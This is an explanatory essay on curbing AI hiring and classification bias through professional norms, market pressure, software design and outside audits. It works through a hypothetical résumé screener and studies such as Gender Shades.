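# Reducing AI bias without statute: norms, market pressure and technical design

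## What it means to regulate AI bias without law

Employers, lenders and advertisers use AI systems to make or guide decisions about people, such as whom to interview, what interest rate to charge and who sees a job advertisement. Algorithmic discrimination is unjustified unequal treatment or outcomes for groups such as races or sexes, caused at least partly by an automated system. Many countries have statutes against discrimination, and some now have statutes about AI, but legislation is only one lever, or means of changing the behaviour of the people who build and use these systems. Others are professional standards, bad publicity, customers' demands and product design.

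Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many American workers apply for jobs through AI screeners. She once chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. In her view, the old legal question of whether a screen measures what the job requires still applies to the new tools.

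### A résumé screener with an impact ratio of 0.6

In a hypothetical case, a software company (the developer) sells a résumé screener to an employer (the deployer), which uses it to decide which applicants to interview. The developer trained the model on the employer's past decisions, in which recruiters favoured group A. The model never receives an applicant's group as an input, but it still favours group A, advancing 300 of 1,000 applicants from that group and 180 of 1,000 from group B.

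A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance, here 30% for group A and 18% for group B. The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group:

0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.6

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. To reach 0.8 while group A stays at 300, the screener would have to advance 240 people from group B, 60 more than now. It could also reach 0.8 by advancing only 225 from group A, which would help no one in group B. The ratio is therefore a crude measure. With ten applicants in each group, a difference of one person, three successes against two, gives a ratio of 0.67. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the rejected applicants could do the job; measures that compare error rates between groups come closer to that.

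Federal agencies led by the EEOC issued the four-fifths rule in 1978, in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains that courts don't have to follow the guidelines, although they usually defer to them and employers rely on them widely. In its 2026 regulatory statement, the EEOC describes its power to make binding rules under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as limited to procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

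The agency's technical assistance document *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how Title VII might apply to AI hiring tools. The agency now plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. National Law Review reported that the agency's regulatory agenda projected final action for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal went to the White House for review. Rescission would remove an official threshold, but auditors, journalists and cautious customers could still divide one selection rate by another, such as 0.18 by 0.30.

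### What counts as discrimination, and where it enters

American courts apply two doctrines of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

Applicants usually have to prove disparate treatment with circumstantial evidence, and the burden shifts between them and the employer. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes one version, in which applicants first show that they belong to a protected class, were qualified, and were turned down for a job that stayed open or went to someone outside the class. The employer must then give a legitimate reason, and the applicant has to prove that the reason is a pretext. For disparate impact, the applicant starts with statistics, such as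 the 0.6. The employer can respond with a business justification, perhaps evidence that the score predicts performance. The applicant can still win by identifying another practice that would serve the employer as well and discriminate less.

The impact doctrine comes from a case about an employer that introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day the Civil Rights Act took effect. One can read the doctrine as a way to expose an employer's well-hidden intent, or as a way to reduce unjustified inequality whatever anyone intended. The choice matters for AI because a screener can disfavour group B without anyone at the developer or the employer intending it, so a search for hidden motives may turn up nothing.

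*Algorithmic Bias and the New Chicago School* (Lee, 2022) traces algorithmic bias to training data and model design. Both contribute to the screener's gap. Its data record whom recruiters liked, so recruiters' prejudices enter the model as if they were facts about merit. The developer also chose to predict recruiters' approval rather than, say, job performance after a year, and chose where to set the cut-off.

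*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) makes much the same diagnosis but reaches a hopeful conclusion. With the right objective and data, an algorithm at least removes the human bias of an unstructured decision, and the people who set the objective have to spell out trade-offs they could otherwise leave vague. *Fairness Drift* (2026) cites some evidence for this from lending, where one finding is that algorithmic lenders discriminate substantially less than face-to-face lenders. A hiring screener with a poor ratio may still be fairer than the recruiters it replaced.

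*Fairness Drift* adds the complication that changes in the market around an algorithm can make it appear biased even when the algorithm stays the same. If a rival employer starts to hire away the strongest candidates from group B, the remaining applicants from that group score lower and the impact ratio drops, although neither the data nor the design has changed. Retraining the model would not address the cause, which is the rival's hiring.

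The definition of algorithmic discrimination depends on the word "unjustified", and scholars dispute what justifies a gap between groups. Kasy (2023) objects in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of bias encode the decision-maker's interests, treating bias as a departure from profit maximisation. By that standard, a screener that perfectly identified profitable hires would be unbiased whatever its impact ratio. Disparate impact doctrine partly answers the objection, because a business reason can excuse a gap only if no less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose.

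### Lessig's four constraints

The usual classification of ways to regulate behavior comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In his account, four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture. He calls them modalities of regulation. He set out the classification in *The New Chicago School* (1998) and applied it to the internet in *The Law of the Horse* (1999).

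Law, norms, markets and architecture differ in who applies them and when they take effect. The state enforces law by punishing people afterwards. A community also enforces norms afterwards, though people who have absorbed a norm hold back without any threat. Markets constrain people through price, at the moment of the exchange. Architecture is the physical world as people find it, including anything people have built, such as a wall or a highway between two neighbourhoods. It works at the moment of action and needs no enforcer. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, quotes Lessig's illustration, the air-conditioned house of a neighbour who is away for the weekend. Law and norms "let you play first", so an intruder faces a trespass charge and the neighbours' contempt only later, while a lock stops him from getting in.

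Law addresses bias in the screener late, because a rejected applicant from group B can sue only after suspecting a pattern that a single rejection does not reveal. Norms influence recruiters and engineers sooner. For instance, many American organisations forbid interviewers to ask about marital status, although *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* notes that the question is not unlawful in itself. The question could still count as evidence of intent in a later dispute, so the norm is partly a response to the statute. If employers refuse to buy a screener with a ratio of 0.6, or insist on a lower price, market pressure gives the developer a reason to fix it before the sale. The developer could also use architecture, building the software to withhold the shortlist until it has calculated both groups' selection rates, so that a recruiter in a hurry could not skip the check.

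Public disapproval and customer pressure can reduce AI bias only if somebody notices it. In one of Lessig's examples about privacy, a shopper notices when a guard follows her around a store writing down every item she looks at, and she can leave. An online shopper can't see the tracking, so she has nothing to react to. A job applicant is in a similar position because she sees only her own rejection. Without selection rates for different groups, the public and customers have nothing to act on.

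### Law at one remove

Lessig calls regulation direct when law commands the behaviour itself, and indirect when law changes the norms, markets or architecture that shape the behaviour. His example is smoking, and a government that wanted to change the screener would have the same options.

| What the law acts on | Smoking (Lessig's example) | The résumé screener |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour itself | Ban smoking | Forbid employers to use screens that do not measure job requirements |
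| The market | Tax cigarettes | Give tax relief to employers that buy independently audited screeners |
| Norms | Pay for an anti-smoking campaign | Pay for courses that teach recruiters to distrust unaudited scores |
| Architecture | Limit the nicotine in cigarettes | Require screeners to hide names and addresses from recruiters |

A government that regulates indirectly still needs legal authority. After the US Food and Drug Administration issued tobacco rules in 1996, a federal appeals court held that the agency had no jurisdiction over tobacco products as companies customarily marketed them. Lessig also worries about how far a government should go in using norms, markets and technical design to regulate. Voters who would oppose a ban may never hear of a rule about software settings.

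Law underlies even the forms of regulation that no government directs. Markets rest on property and contract law, as Lessig points out. *Lex Reformatica* (2026) similarly observes that law indirectly shaped the early web, which grew up largely free of direct regulation. "Without law" is therefore a matter of degree. In practice, it means that no statute requires the particular result, such as a higher selection rate for group B, so something else has to bring it about.

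Lessig argues that regulators must find the best mix of constraints, which depends on how easily each one can change. Norms may be enough in a small, close-knit community. A modern office can use transparent cubicles to police behaviour by design, an option that hardly existed in tenth-century Europe. In cyberspace, he expected the regulation of code to be most effective.

Lee applies the scheme to algorithmic bias. Lee observes that most legal scholars propose direct regulation, through a right to an explanation or a duty of transparency. Lee examines what indirect regulation could do and concludes that an effective approach will be the right mixture of direct and indirect regulation through architecture, norms, the market and the law. This conclusion is hard to dispute, partly because it does not specify the right mixture. The mixture depends on how much each of the four affects real decisions,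 which cannot be determined by classifying them.

The boundary between direct and indirect is also slippery in just the cases that Lee has in view. A duty to publish the screener's impact ratio commands publication directly. Its effect on discrimination is indirect, and runs through whichever customers and critics read the number. (Lessig admits that the distinction has a troubled history and declines to draw a sharp line.)

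### Does the scheme trust markets too much?

Mayer-Schonberger (2008), in *Demystifying Lessig*, criticises the reasoning that Lessig builds on the four constraints, mainly in his book *Code*. He argues that *Code* turns social problems into problems of consumer choice, where companies behave well because their customers can leave. He thinks this is a poor model of privacy, because millions of individuals each face well-organised firms, and because a society may want to protect people more than they would negotiate for themselves. He prefers arrangements that give people a continuing say in how others use their information, and sees European data protection law as one.

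His objection applies even more strongly to hiring than to privacy. Employers buy the screener, so the rejected applicants it harms can't respond by refusing to buy it. Competition among developers will improve whatever employers care about, whether that is the impact ratio or only speed.

Lessig proposes disclosure as a remedy for badly informed choice, but Mayer-Schonberger thinks Lessig overrates that too. Economists in Friedrich Hayek's Austrian school think unequal knowledge encourages innovation, because firms invest in the hope of a temporary advantage that forced disclosure would take away. A developer might well make this argument against disclosing how its model works. The argument is much weaker against publishing an impact ratio, which shows the screener's effect on applicants but almost nothing about how it works.

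Mayer-Schonberger also objects to Lessig's one-way account of cause and effect, in which markets drive technology and technology then shapes society. He tests it against the history of cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a returning browser. Lessig says cookies were invented for commerce and led to ever more tracking. In fact, the engineers at Netscape, an early browser company, meant cookies to expire when the user quit the browser, and online shops worked out how to make them last. Privacy advocates and informed users objected. In 1997 the engineers wrote a new standard that gave users more information, and browser makers added controls for refusing cookies. No regulator had threatened them, and they faced no market threat because two companies dominated, both gave their browsers away, and unhappy users had almost no alternatives.

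The episode weakens Lessig's causal chain. It is fairly encouraging for anyone who hopes to reduce bias without a statute, since the norms of engineers and users changed a product when neither law nor price required it. The change was modest, though, because the new standard accepted long-lived cookies and gave people ways to manage them. Users also repurpose technology, for better or worse. Apple built the iPod for music, and outsiders made it a device for podcasts. Similarly, an employer can use a score as an automatic cut-off when the developer offered it as one aid among several.

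I think Lessig's list of four constraints still holds, since *The Law of the Horse* already acknowledges that each one influences the others in ways that defy simple description. However, the list doesn't account for history.

Cohen (2023) finds that the field's two founding texts, *Code* and Joel Reidenberg's earlier article "Lex Informatica", have blind spots that persist today. On algorithmic bias, *Lex Reformatica* draws on work by Richardson to argue for close study of the laws, customs and social practices through which bias recurs. Such practices also shaped the screener's training data, because recruiters' choices reflect who could attend which school and live in which neighbourhood. The four constraints had been shaping those things for decades before anyone wrote the software.

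### Is software just another wall?

Grimmelmann agrees that software constrains people, but he treats it as a separate modality of regulation, with its own predictable traits, instead of grouping it with physical constraints such as walls and locks. Like a wall, a program works without further human effort and prevents an act instead of punishing it. But a programmer can implement almost any rule that she can state precisely, and apply it to billions of cases at very little extra cost, while a builder is far more limited by physical materials.

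Software follows rules and leaves no room for discretion, so a hiring screener with a cut-off score cannot make an exception for an applicant who spent five years nursing a parent. Software can also be opaque even to the people who write it. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, played worse chess than their program and did not fully understand the rule it followed. People can ignore many legal rules until somebody goes to court, whereas a software decision takes effect at once. Software also breaks suddenly, and one faulty update to the screener could reach every employer that uses it on the same morning.

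Part of the argument is out of date. In 2005 Grimmelmann wrote that the only facts relevant to a program's decision were those its programmer had considered relevant. A model that learns from data also picks up relationships that nobody specified, such as a link between group membership and a hobby or postcode. This makes the opacity worse and explains how the screener can disfavour group B without receiving the group as an input.

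*Regulation by Software*, a Princeton CITP blog post about Grimmelmann's article, reports an objection from Dan Simon and other commenters. If every designed object regulates, including toothpicks and squeaky tennis shoes, they argued, it is not very useful to learn that software does. This is a fair criticism of the bare slogan "code is law", but Grimmelmann's list of traits is more useful because it can be used to predict where software will regulate well. He expects software to suit online auctions, whose rules are simple and familiar, and to cause trouble when companies use it to restrict the copying of digital media.

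In hiring, software can calculate two groups' selection rates before releasing a shortlist. Deciding whether a business reason justifies the gap between them requires judgment, and a program can only apply a judgment that somebody has already made. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (2025) studies measures that make violations impossible or unfeasibly difficult. Hiding applicants' names from recruiters comes close to this for one kind of disparate treatment, but no comparable measure exists for disparate impact. Software design can still be classed as architecture, though it is less simple and less sturdy than a physical barrier such as a wall.

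### When the government is the customer

Suppose a city refuses to buy the screener until its impact ratio reaches 0.8. This is a market constraint, since the developer loses a sale and pays no fine, and any large company could make the same demand. But the city spends public money under legal authority. If a statute or an executive order dictates the condition, the purchase is indirect regulation through the market.

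American civil rights policy has long worked this way. Presidents issued executive orders against discrimination as early as 1941, more than two decades before Title VII. Congress later used its "power of the purse" in Title VI, on race, and Title IX, on sex in education, which is why both cover only organisations that receive federal funds. The four-fifths rule also appears in the part of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) that deals with public contracts.

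Unlike an ordinary prohibition, these conditions can be avoided by turning down the money that comes with them. Grove City College, a conservative Christian college, still avoids Title IX by forbidding its students to take federal loans or grants. Likewise, a developer that dislikes the city's terms can sell to someone else. Title VII, by contrast, applies to the employers it covers whether or not they take government money.

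## Professional and workplace norms

A norm is an expectation that peers, employers or the public enforce. Suppose an engineer at the résumé screener's developer calculates both groups' selection rates before every release. If she does it only because she likes to be thorough, and nobody minds when she skips it, it is a habit. It becomes a norm once her colleagues refuse to approve a release without the figures, or think less of her for leaving them out. A fairness pledge on the company's website remains a published principle until somebody would object to a breach. If a statute requires the figures, the state can punish the company for omitting them even if nobody who works there objects.

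Norms could change the screener in several ways. A university course might teach the engineer to look for postcodes and hobbies that stand in for group membership. A colleague reviewing her code might send it back because it doesn't test the impact ratio. Managers could hire people who already care about bias. An engineer can refuse to build a feature, and one who ships a discriminatory product may lose the respect of potential employers. Norms can also work against group B. In an office that admires fast releases, an engineer who delays the screener because its impact ratio is 0.6 violates the office's norm.

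### The case for accountability from within

In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) argues that society should stop relying on the state alone to address algorithmic bias. She observes that private companies now decide who gets a job, a loan or an insurance policy, while constitutional guarantees such as due process mostly restrain the government. Even when a rejected applicant suspects the algorithm is biased, the developer can refuse to reveal the code by claiming it is a trade secret.

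Title VII binds private employers, but Katyal agrees with the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst that it fits data mining poorly. When a legitimate business reason conflicts with a discriminatory effect, they conclude, "a tie goes to the employer". An employer that tries to correct the effect can also run into legal trouble. In the 2009 case Ricci v. DeStefano, the city of New Haven refused to certify the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because they would have had a disparate impact by race. The Supreme Court held that the refusal was disparate treatment of the white firefighters who might have been promoted. An employer that reweighted the screener's scores after seeing how few people from group B advanced might face a similar claim.

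She concedes that government intervention would be much more effective than private accountability. Her case for the latter rests partly on the reluctance of federal and state legislators, when she wrote, to act on AI. Some AI statutes have passed since then, which weakens that part of her case, though a state legislature can't undo Ricci.

In her later foreword, *Lex Reformatica*, she draws on the essays she introduces to warn that technology norms developed outside clear legal restraint can flourish to the detriment of equality, privacy and due process. The warning concerns norms the industry already has. Her earlier article proposed codes of conduct, "human impact statements" and protection for whistleblowers to give it better ones.

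### Does a code of ethics change what developers do?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, adopted its first code of ethics in 1972 and last revised it in 2018. Under the current version, members should be fair and take action not to discriminate. The ACM also publishes a booklet that pairs the code with worked examples, and calls it just a starting point. Members who break the code can lose their membership, but people can write software without being members.

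A separate ACM statement on algorithms, from 2017, addresses the screener's problem more directly. Katyal lists its seven principles, which include explaining decisions, letting people challenge them and testing models for discriminatory harm. The principle on the origin of data asks developers to describe how they collected their training data and to explore the biases the collection may have introduced. A developer that followed it would have had to record that the screener learned from recruiters' preferences. Katyal also singles out the British Computer Society's code, which requires members not to discriminate in their professional activities by sex, race, age, disability and other traits. An engineer could follow that rule in all dealings with colleagues and still release a screener with a ratio of 0.6.

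McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code's effect experimentally. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 scenarios on matters such as user data, intellectual property and honesty to customers, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

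The two groups' answers showed no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 scenarios, among either the students or the professionals. The researchers had tracked whether the students opened the full code, and excluding the two who had barely looked at the material did not change this result.

The null result has limits. The questionnaire measured what people said they would do. With 78 people in the group that saw the code and 90 in the other, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The control group had also read an appeal to strong ethical standards, so the comparison shows only what the code adds to such an appeal. None of the eight scenarios that the paper labels by topic concerns discrimination. Research in other fields is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant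 effect.

Still, a later trial had a similar result. *Codes of ethics in IT* (Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals to see a multimedia version of the 2018 ACM code or no code, and found no measurable difference between the two groups' answers. The paper presents the trial as building on prior work and doesn't call it a replication. It also describes the exposure as passive, which leaves open whether more active training would do better.

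Such training might cover notorious failures, since it is plausible that engineers learn more from them than from a list of principles. In the 2018 experiment, one scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards said they would write such software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, so those 19 may have differed in other ways.

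Codes may also fail because they give engineers too little to act on, according to research cited in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025). *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes interviews at three Finnish healthcare startups, where staff sometimes voiced ethical concerns but had no clear way to address them in the product.

### Reminding engineers while they build a model

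In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) studied about 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them on a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers. Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict mathematical ability from the biographical details on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people whose real test results the researchers had.

The engineers were randomly assigned to four groups. The first received sound training data, and the second received data from a skewed sample of people. The third received the skewed data and a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the skewed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

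The reminder resembles what a colleague or manager might say in an office with a norm against bias. It made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their predictions less erratic. It did much less to reduce systematic error, which can put a whole group at a disadvantage. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias. However, most engineers didn't follow its advice, and the result was worse algorithms than the reminder alone produced.

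Biased training data was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with good data worked longer and responded more to incentives. For the résumé screener, this suggests that a norm of questioning the training data would achieve more than a norm of keeping bias in mind. An engineer who thought harder about fairness would still be fitting a model to the recruiters' old decisions.

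The experiment also has implications for hiring. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that code was less biased when written by female or minority engineers, or by engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias. But engineers of the same gender tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions from a man's model and a woman's model improved accuracy. A developer with a mixed team would therefore gain more by combining its members' models than by expecting any one member to spot the bias.

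### Why medical ethics may be a poor model

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had noted that these closely resembled the classic principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that the resemblance is falsely reassuring because AI development lacks the conditions that allow principles to influence doctors.

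One condition is a common aim. Doctors exist to promote patients' health, and they owe patients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put patients' interests first. Employees of an AI company owe their main fiduciary duty to its shareholders. The screener's developer, for instance, has made no promise to applicants. Hospitals have to watch their budgets too, but Mittelstadt answers that strict regulation prevents them from sacrificing patients to profit, and that no unified framework does this for AI.

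Medicine also has a long professional history, much of it shaped by disasters. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi human experiments, and the Belmont Report followed abuses that included the Tuskegee syphilis study. Software engineering has no general licensing scheme and no comparably rich account of what a good engineer does. Mittelstadt accepts that professional bodies could write one but expects them to struggle, because large teams share responsibility for a system and its makers may never learn whom it harmed. For example, the screener's engineers won't meet any of the 820 people from group B whom it rejected.

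Principles also have to be turned into practice. Medicine does this through hospital ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents for hard cases. AI developers, by contrast, may all endorse "fairness" while one means equal selection rates and another means equal accuracy. Mittelstadt argues that every step from a principle to a technical requirement needs its own justification, so agreement on the principle settles very little. Measures such as the impact ratio help by giving engineers something definite to calculate, but somebody still has to defend the choice of measure.

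Mittelstadt's remaining premise is that medicine can hold people to account through legal and professional bodies. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises his argument, adds that legally backed institutions rigorously review the medical bodies themselves, and that AI ethics had no equivalent yet. If this is the condition that matters most, his argument is that norms need law behind them. He comes close to saying so when he writes that the principled approach could count as a success if AI ethics led to a regulatory framework with clear duties to the people affected.

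Mittelstadt's argument is better as a diagnosis than as a forecast. Mittelstadt identifies what medicine has but doesn't isolate which part makes doctors behave well, and grants that medical standards have not prevented all negligence. Medicine's norms took a long time to form. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, took a paternalistic view of the doctor's duty, and respect for patients' own choices grew only later. Broad principles can slowly change what a profession regards as normal, and a questionnaire that takes a few minutes would not detect that change. In *The Role of Professional Norms in AI Governance*, Gasser and Schmitt (2019) say they think professional norms can play only a limited role and are not a sufficient response, but they call themselves optimists about what can develop from the bottom up.

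### Impact statements, model cards and datasheets

Katyal proposes a human impact statement to supply the missing method. She borrows the idea from US environmental law, which requires agencies to report in detail on the effects of major federal actions. A company would first commit publicly to fairness and accountability, then separate the role of the programmer, who builds the model, from that of a controller, who answers for compliance.

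Before release, the company would identify the groups the model might affect, examine how its errors affect each one and check for adverse impact. It would also compare less discriminatory alternatives in enough detail for reviewers to judge them, and explain its preference. After release, it would keep testing and refining the system. For the screener, the controller would have a record of the 0.6 ratio and an estimate of what the ratio would be if the model predicted job performance instead of recruiters' approval.

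She admits that such statements take time and money, and that without an underlying commitment they can become a formality. Existing versions give some reason for concern. Several US states prepare racial impact statements on proposed criminal laws, but legislators can pass a law even when its statement predicts a racial disparity. European data protection law requires private companies as well as public bodies to assess high-risk data processing, but doesn't require them to publish the result.

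AI researchers have developed their own voluntary documents. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short report on a trained model's intended uses and its test results for different demographic groups. Timnit Gebru and colleagues designed the datasheet, which gives similar information about a dataset, including how its makers collected it and which subpopulations it identifies. In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required authors to discuss the broader impact of their research, including possible harms, and the next year it moved the subject into a checklist.

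A completed model card for the screener would show selection rates for groups A and B side by side, but developers often leave out the parts that would reveal bias. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. Even a complete card may be only symbolic compliance if nobody changes the model after reading it.

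### Protecting the engineer who speaks up

A company that writes its own impact statement has an interest in making it reassuring, so Katyal wants to protect employees who know it is misleading. She relies on the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 US statute that mainly helps companies sue over stolen secrets. The Act also gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer could take the screener's code and test results to a lawyer, who could assess whether anyone had broken Title VII. The developer could not hold her liable under trade secret law for that disclosure.

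The argument for whistleblowers is that they already have information outsiders lack. Katyal reports that employees' tips led to nearly 40% of initial detections in fraud cases, compared with 16.5% for internal audits and 13.4% for management review. Discrimination may be harder to recognise than fraud, because a forged invoice is clearly wrong, while an engineer who sees a ratio of 0.6 knows only that the employer might have to justify it.

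She cites survey experiments in which the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked about 2,000 employees how they would respond to an employer's illegal scheme. Offering money for reports had more influence when the misconduct seemed minor, and could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when employees felt strongly that it was unethical. The immunity offers no reward, so it will probably work best in companies whose engineers already regard a biased model as a serious wrong.

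Katyal acknowledges gaps in the proposal. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, academics or the public. Source code reveals little about discrimination until someone runs data through it. Companies might respond by letting fewer employees see the model, and courts have little sympathy for disgruntled staff who take documents in bulk. The proposal also depends on two statutes, one that grants the immunity and another that the employee must suspect someone has broken.

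### How long do company commitments last?

Employees can also openly pressure their employer as a group. In 2018, thousands of Google staff protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that included a pledge not to build weapons and an objective of avoiding unfair bias. In 2019, Mittelstadt found some cause for hope in the internal protests at Google.

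Google rewrote its AI principles in February 2025 and removed the weapons pledge. Avoiding unfair bias, previously one of seven headline objectives, became part of a sentence about design, testing and safeguards. Some employees mocked the revision on an internal message board, according to Business Insider, but Google kept the change. The shorter wording doesn't prove that Google's engineers test for bias less than before, but it gives employees who want more testing less to cite.

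Meta went further with its own hiring norms. In January 2025 it told staff that it was ending its diversity programmes, including the practice of considering a diverse slate of candidates for open jobs. It cited a changing legal and policy landscape, and promised practices that would mitigate bias for everyone. The programmes concerned Meta's workforce, not its models, and given what Cowgill and colleagues found about engineers' demographics, it would be rash to assume that ending them will make the models more biased. But the company's explanation shows how much a workplace norm can depend on law and politics.

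Mittelstadt had expected this fragility. He argues that a threat to a company's reputation matters only while the public remembers it, and that employees who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences. He considers it unacceptable that people's vital interests should depend on developers' convictions or on public outcry. An engineer who objects to one screener's impact ratio may have neither the thousands of supportive colleagues nor the press coverage that the Google protesters had in 2018.

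## Outside audits and public criticism

Outside auditors are researchers, journalists or campaigners who test a system without working for its maker. They can't order the maker to change anything, so they rely on publicity. An auditor who objects to the résumé screener's impact ratio can take the figure straight to customers and the press, while an engineer at the company has to persuade her employer.

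### How an outside audit works

The auditor first chooses a measure, because "biased" could refer to selection rates, error rates or something else. Sometimes she then builds a test set, a collection of cases with known correct answers and enough people from each group to compare error rates. For hiring, she is more likely to write matched pairs of applications, identical except for the applicant's name, which most readers would associate with a particular group. She submits the cases, often through the same interface as paying customers, and counts the results for each group. She then decides whether to name the company when she publishes the results.

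Economists tested human recruiters with matched pairs long before anyone tested software this way. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

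Testing pairs of applications that differ only in name could miss the problem with the invented résumé screener. If its model ignores names and infers group membership from postcodes and hobbies, both applications in every pair will get the same score, and the auditor will find no gap even though the impact ratio is still 0.6. Swapping names tests for disparate treatment, but detecting disparate impact would require the results of real applicants, or of invented ones whose postcodes and hobbies differ between groups as real applicants' do.

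Companies also audit themselves or pay others to do it. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, describes a common classification of audits as first-, second- or third-party, based on who the auditors are and their incentives. A company's own staff (first party) can see the code and training data, but their employer decides whether anyone else reads the results. A paid consultant (second party) may get similar access but hope for another contract. Outsiders with no contract (third party) usually see only the system's inputs and outputs, but they can publish unfavorable results without the company's permission. A law can also require an audit, as New York City's does for some hiring tools.

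Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini argue in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that algorithmic audits are increasingly popular but poorly defined. A customer who reads that a vendor has "audited" its screening tool therefore needs to ask who tested it, what they measured, and who chose to release the result.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known outside audit of an AI product, tested software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is female or male. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the usual test sets hid errors because most of the faces in them were light-skinned (79.6% in one US government benchmark and 86.2% in another popular set). A product could fail on many dark-skinned women and still earn a good overall score.

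The researchers built their own test set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). They chose these countries to get a wide range of skin tones and because many of their members of parliament were women. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale that doctors use to judge skin cancer risk, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker".

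In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. All three offered public demonstrations. The table gives the share of each group that each product got wrong.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
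| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors. Overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, obscured this disparity, and splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone would still have understated it.

Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed South Africa separately because the European parliaments tended to supply sharper photographs, which might have explained some of this pattern. South Africa's photographs were consistent in quality, and its members' skin types varied most. The pattern held there, and all of Microsoft's errors were on darker women.

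Buolamwini and Gebru's audit didn't establish why the products failed. They suggested that dark skin might go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or woman, that the training data lacked. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes experiments from which researchers concluded that skin type by itself had a minimal effect on the outcome. A company that corrected only for skin tone might therefore have fixed very little.

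### Did naming the companies make a difference?

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's rate for this group started at 20.8%, so even the smallest of those falls would have left it at about 3%. Overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

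The follow-up audit also tested two companies that the first had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the product from Kairos, a smaller face-analysis company, misclassified 22.5%. Both error rates were similar to those of the named companies in 2017.

The comparison shows that the named companies were ahead of Amazon and Kairos in August 2018. It can't show that they had improved faster, because nobody had scored Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and those two might have started from an even worse position. Buolamwini and Gebru also didn't choose which companies to name at random. They chose Microsoft and IBM partly for their large investments in AI and their market share, and companies like that might have improved quickly without being named.

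The pattern of improvement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Errors fell most for darker women, the group the audit had highlighted, but that group also had the most room to improve, whereas Microsoft already made no errors on lighter men.

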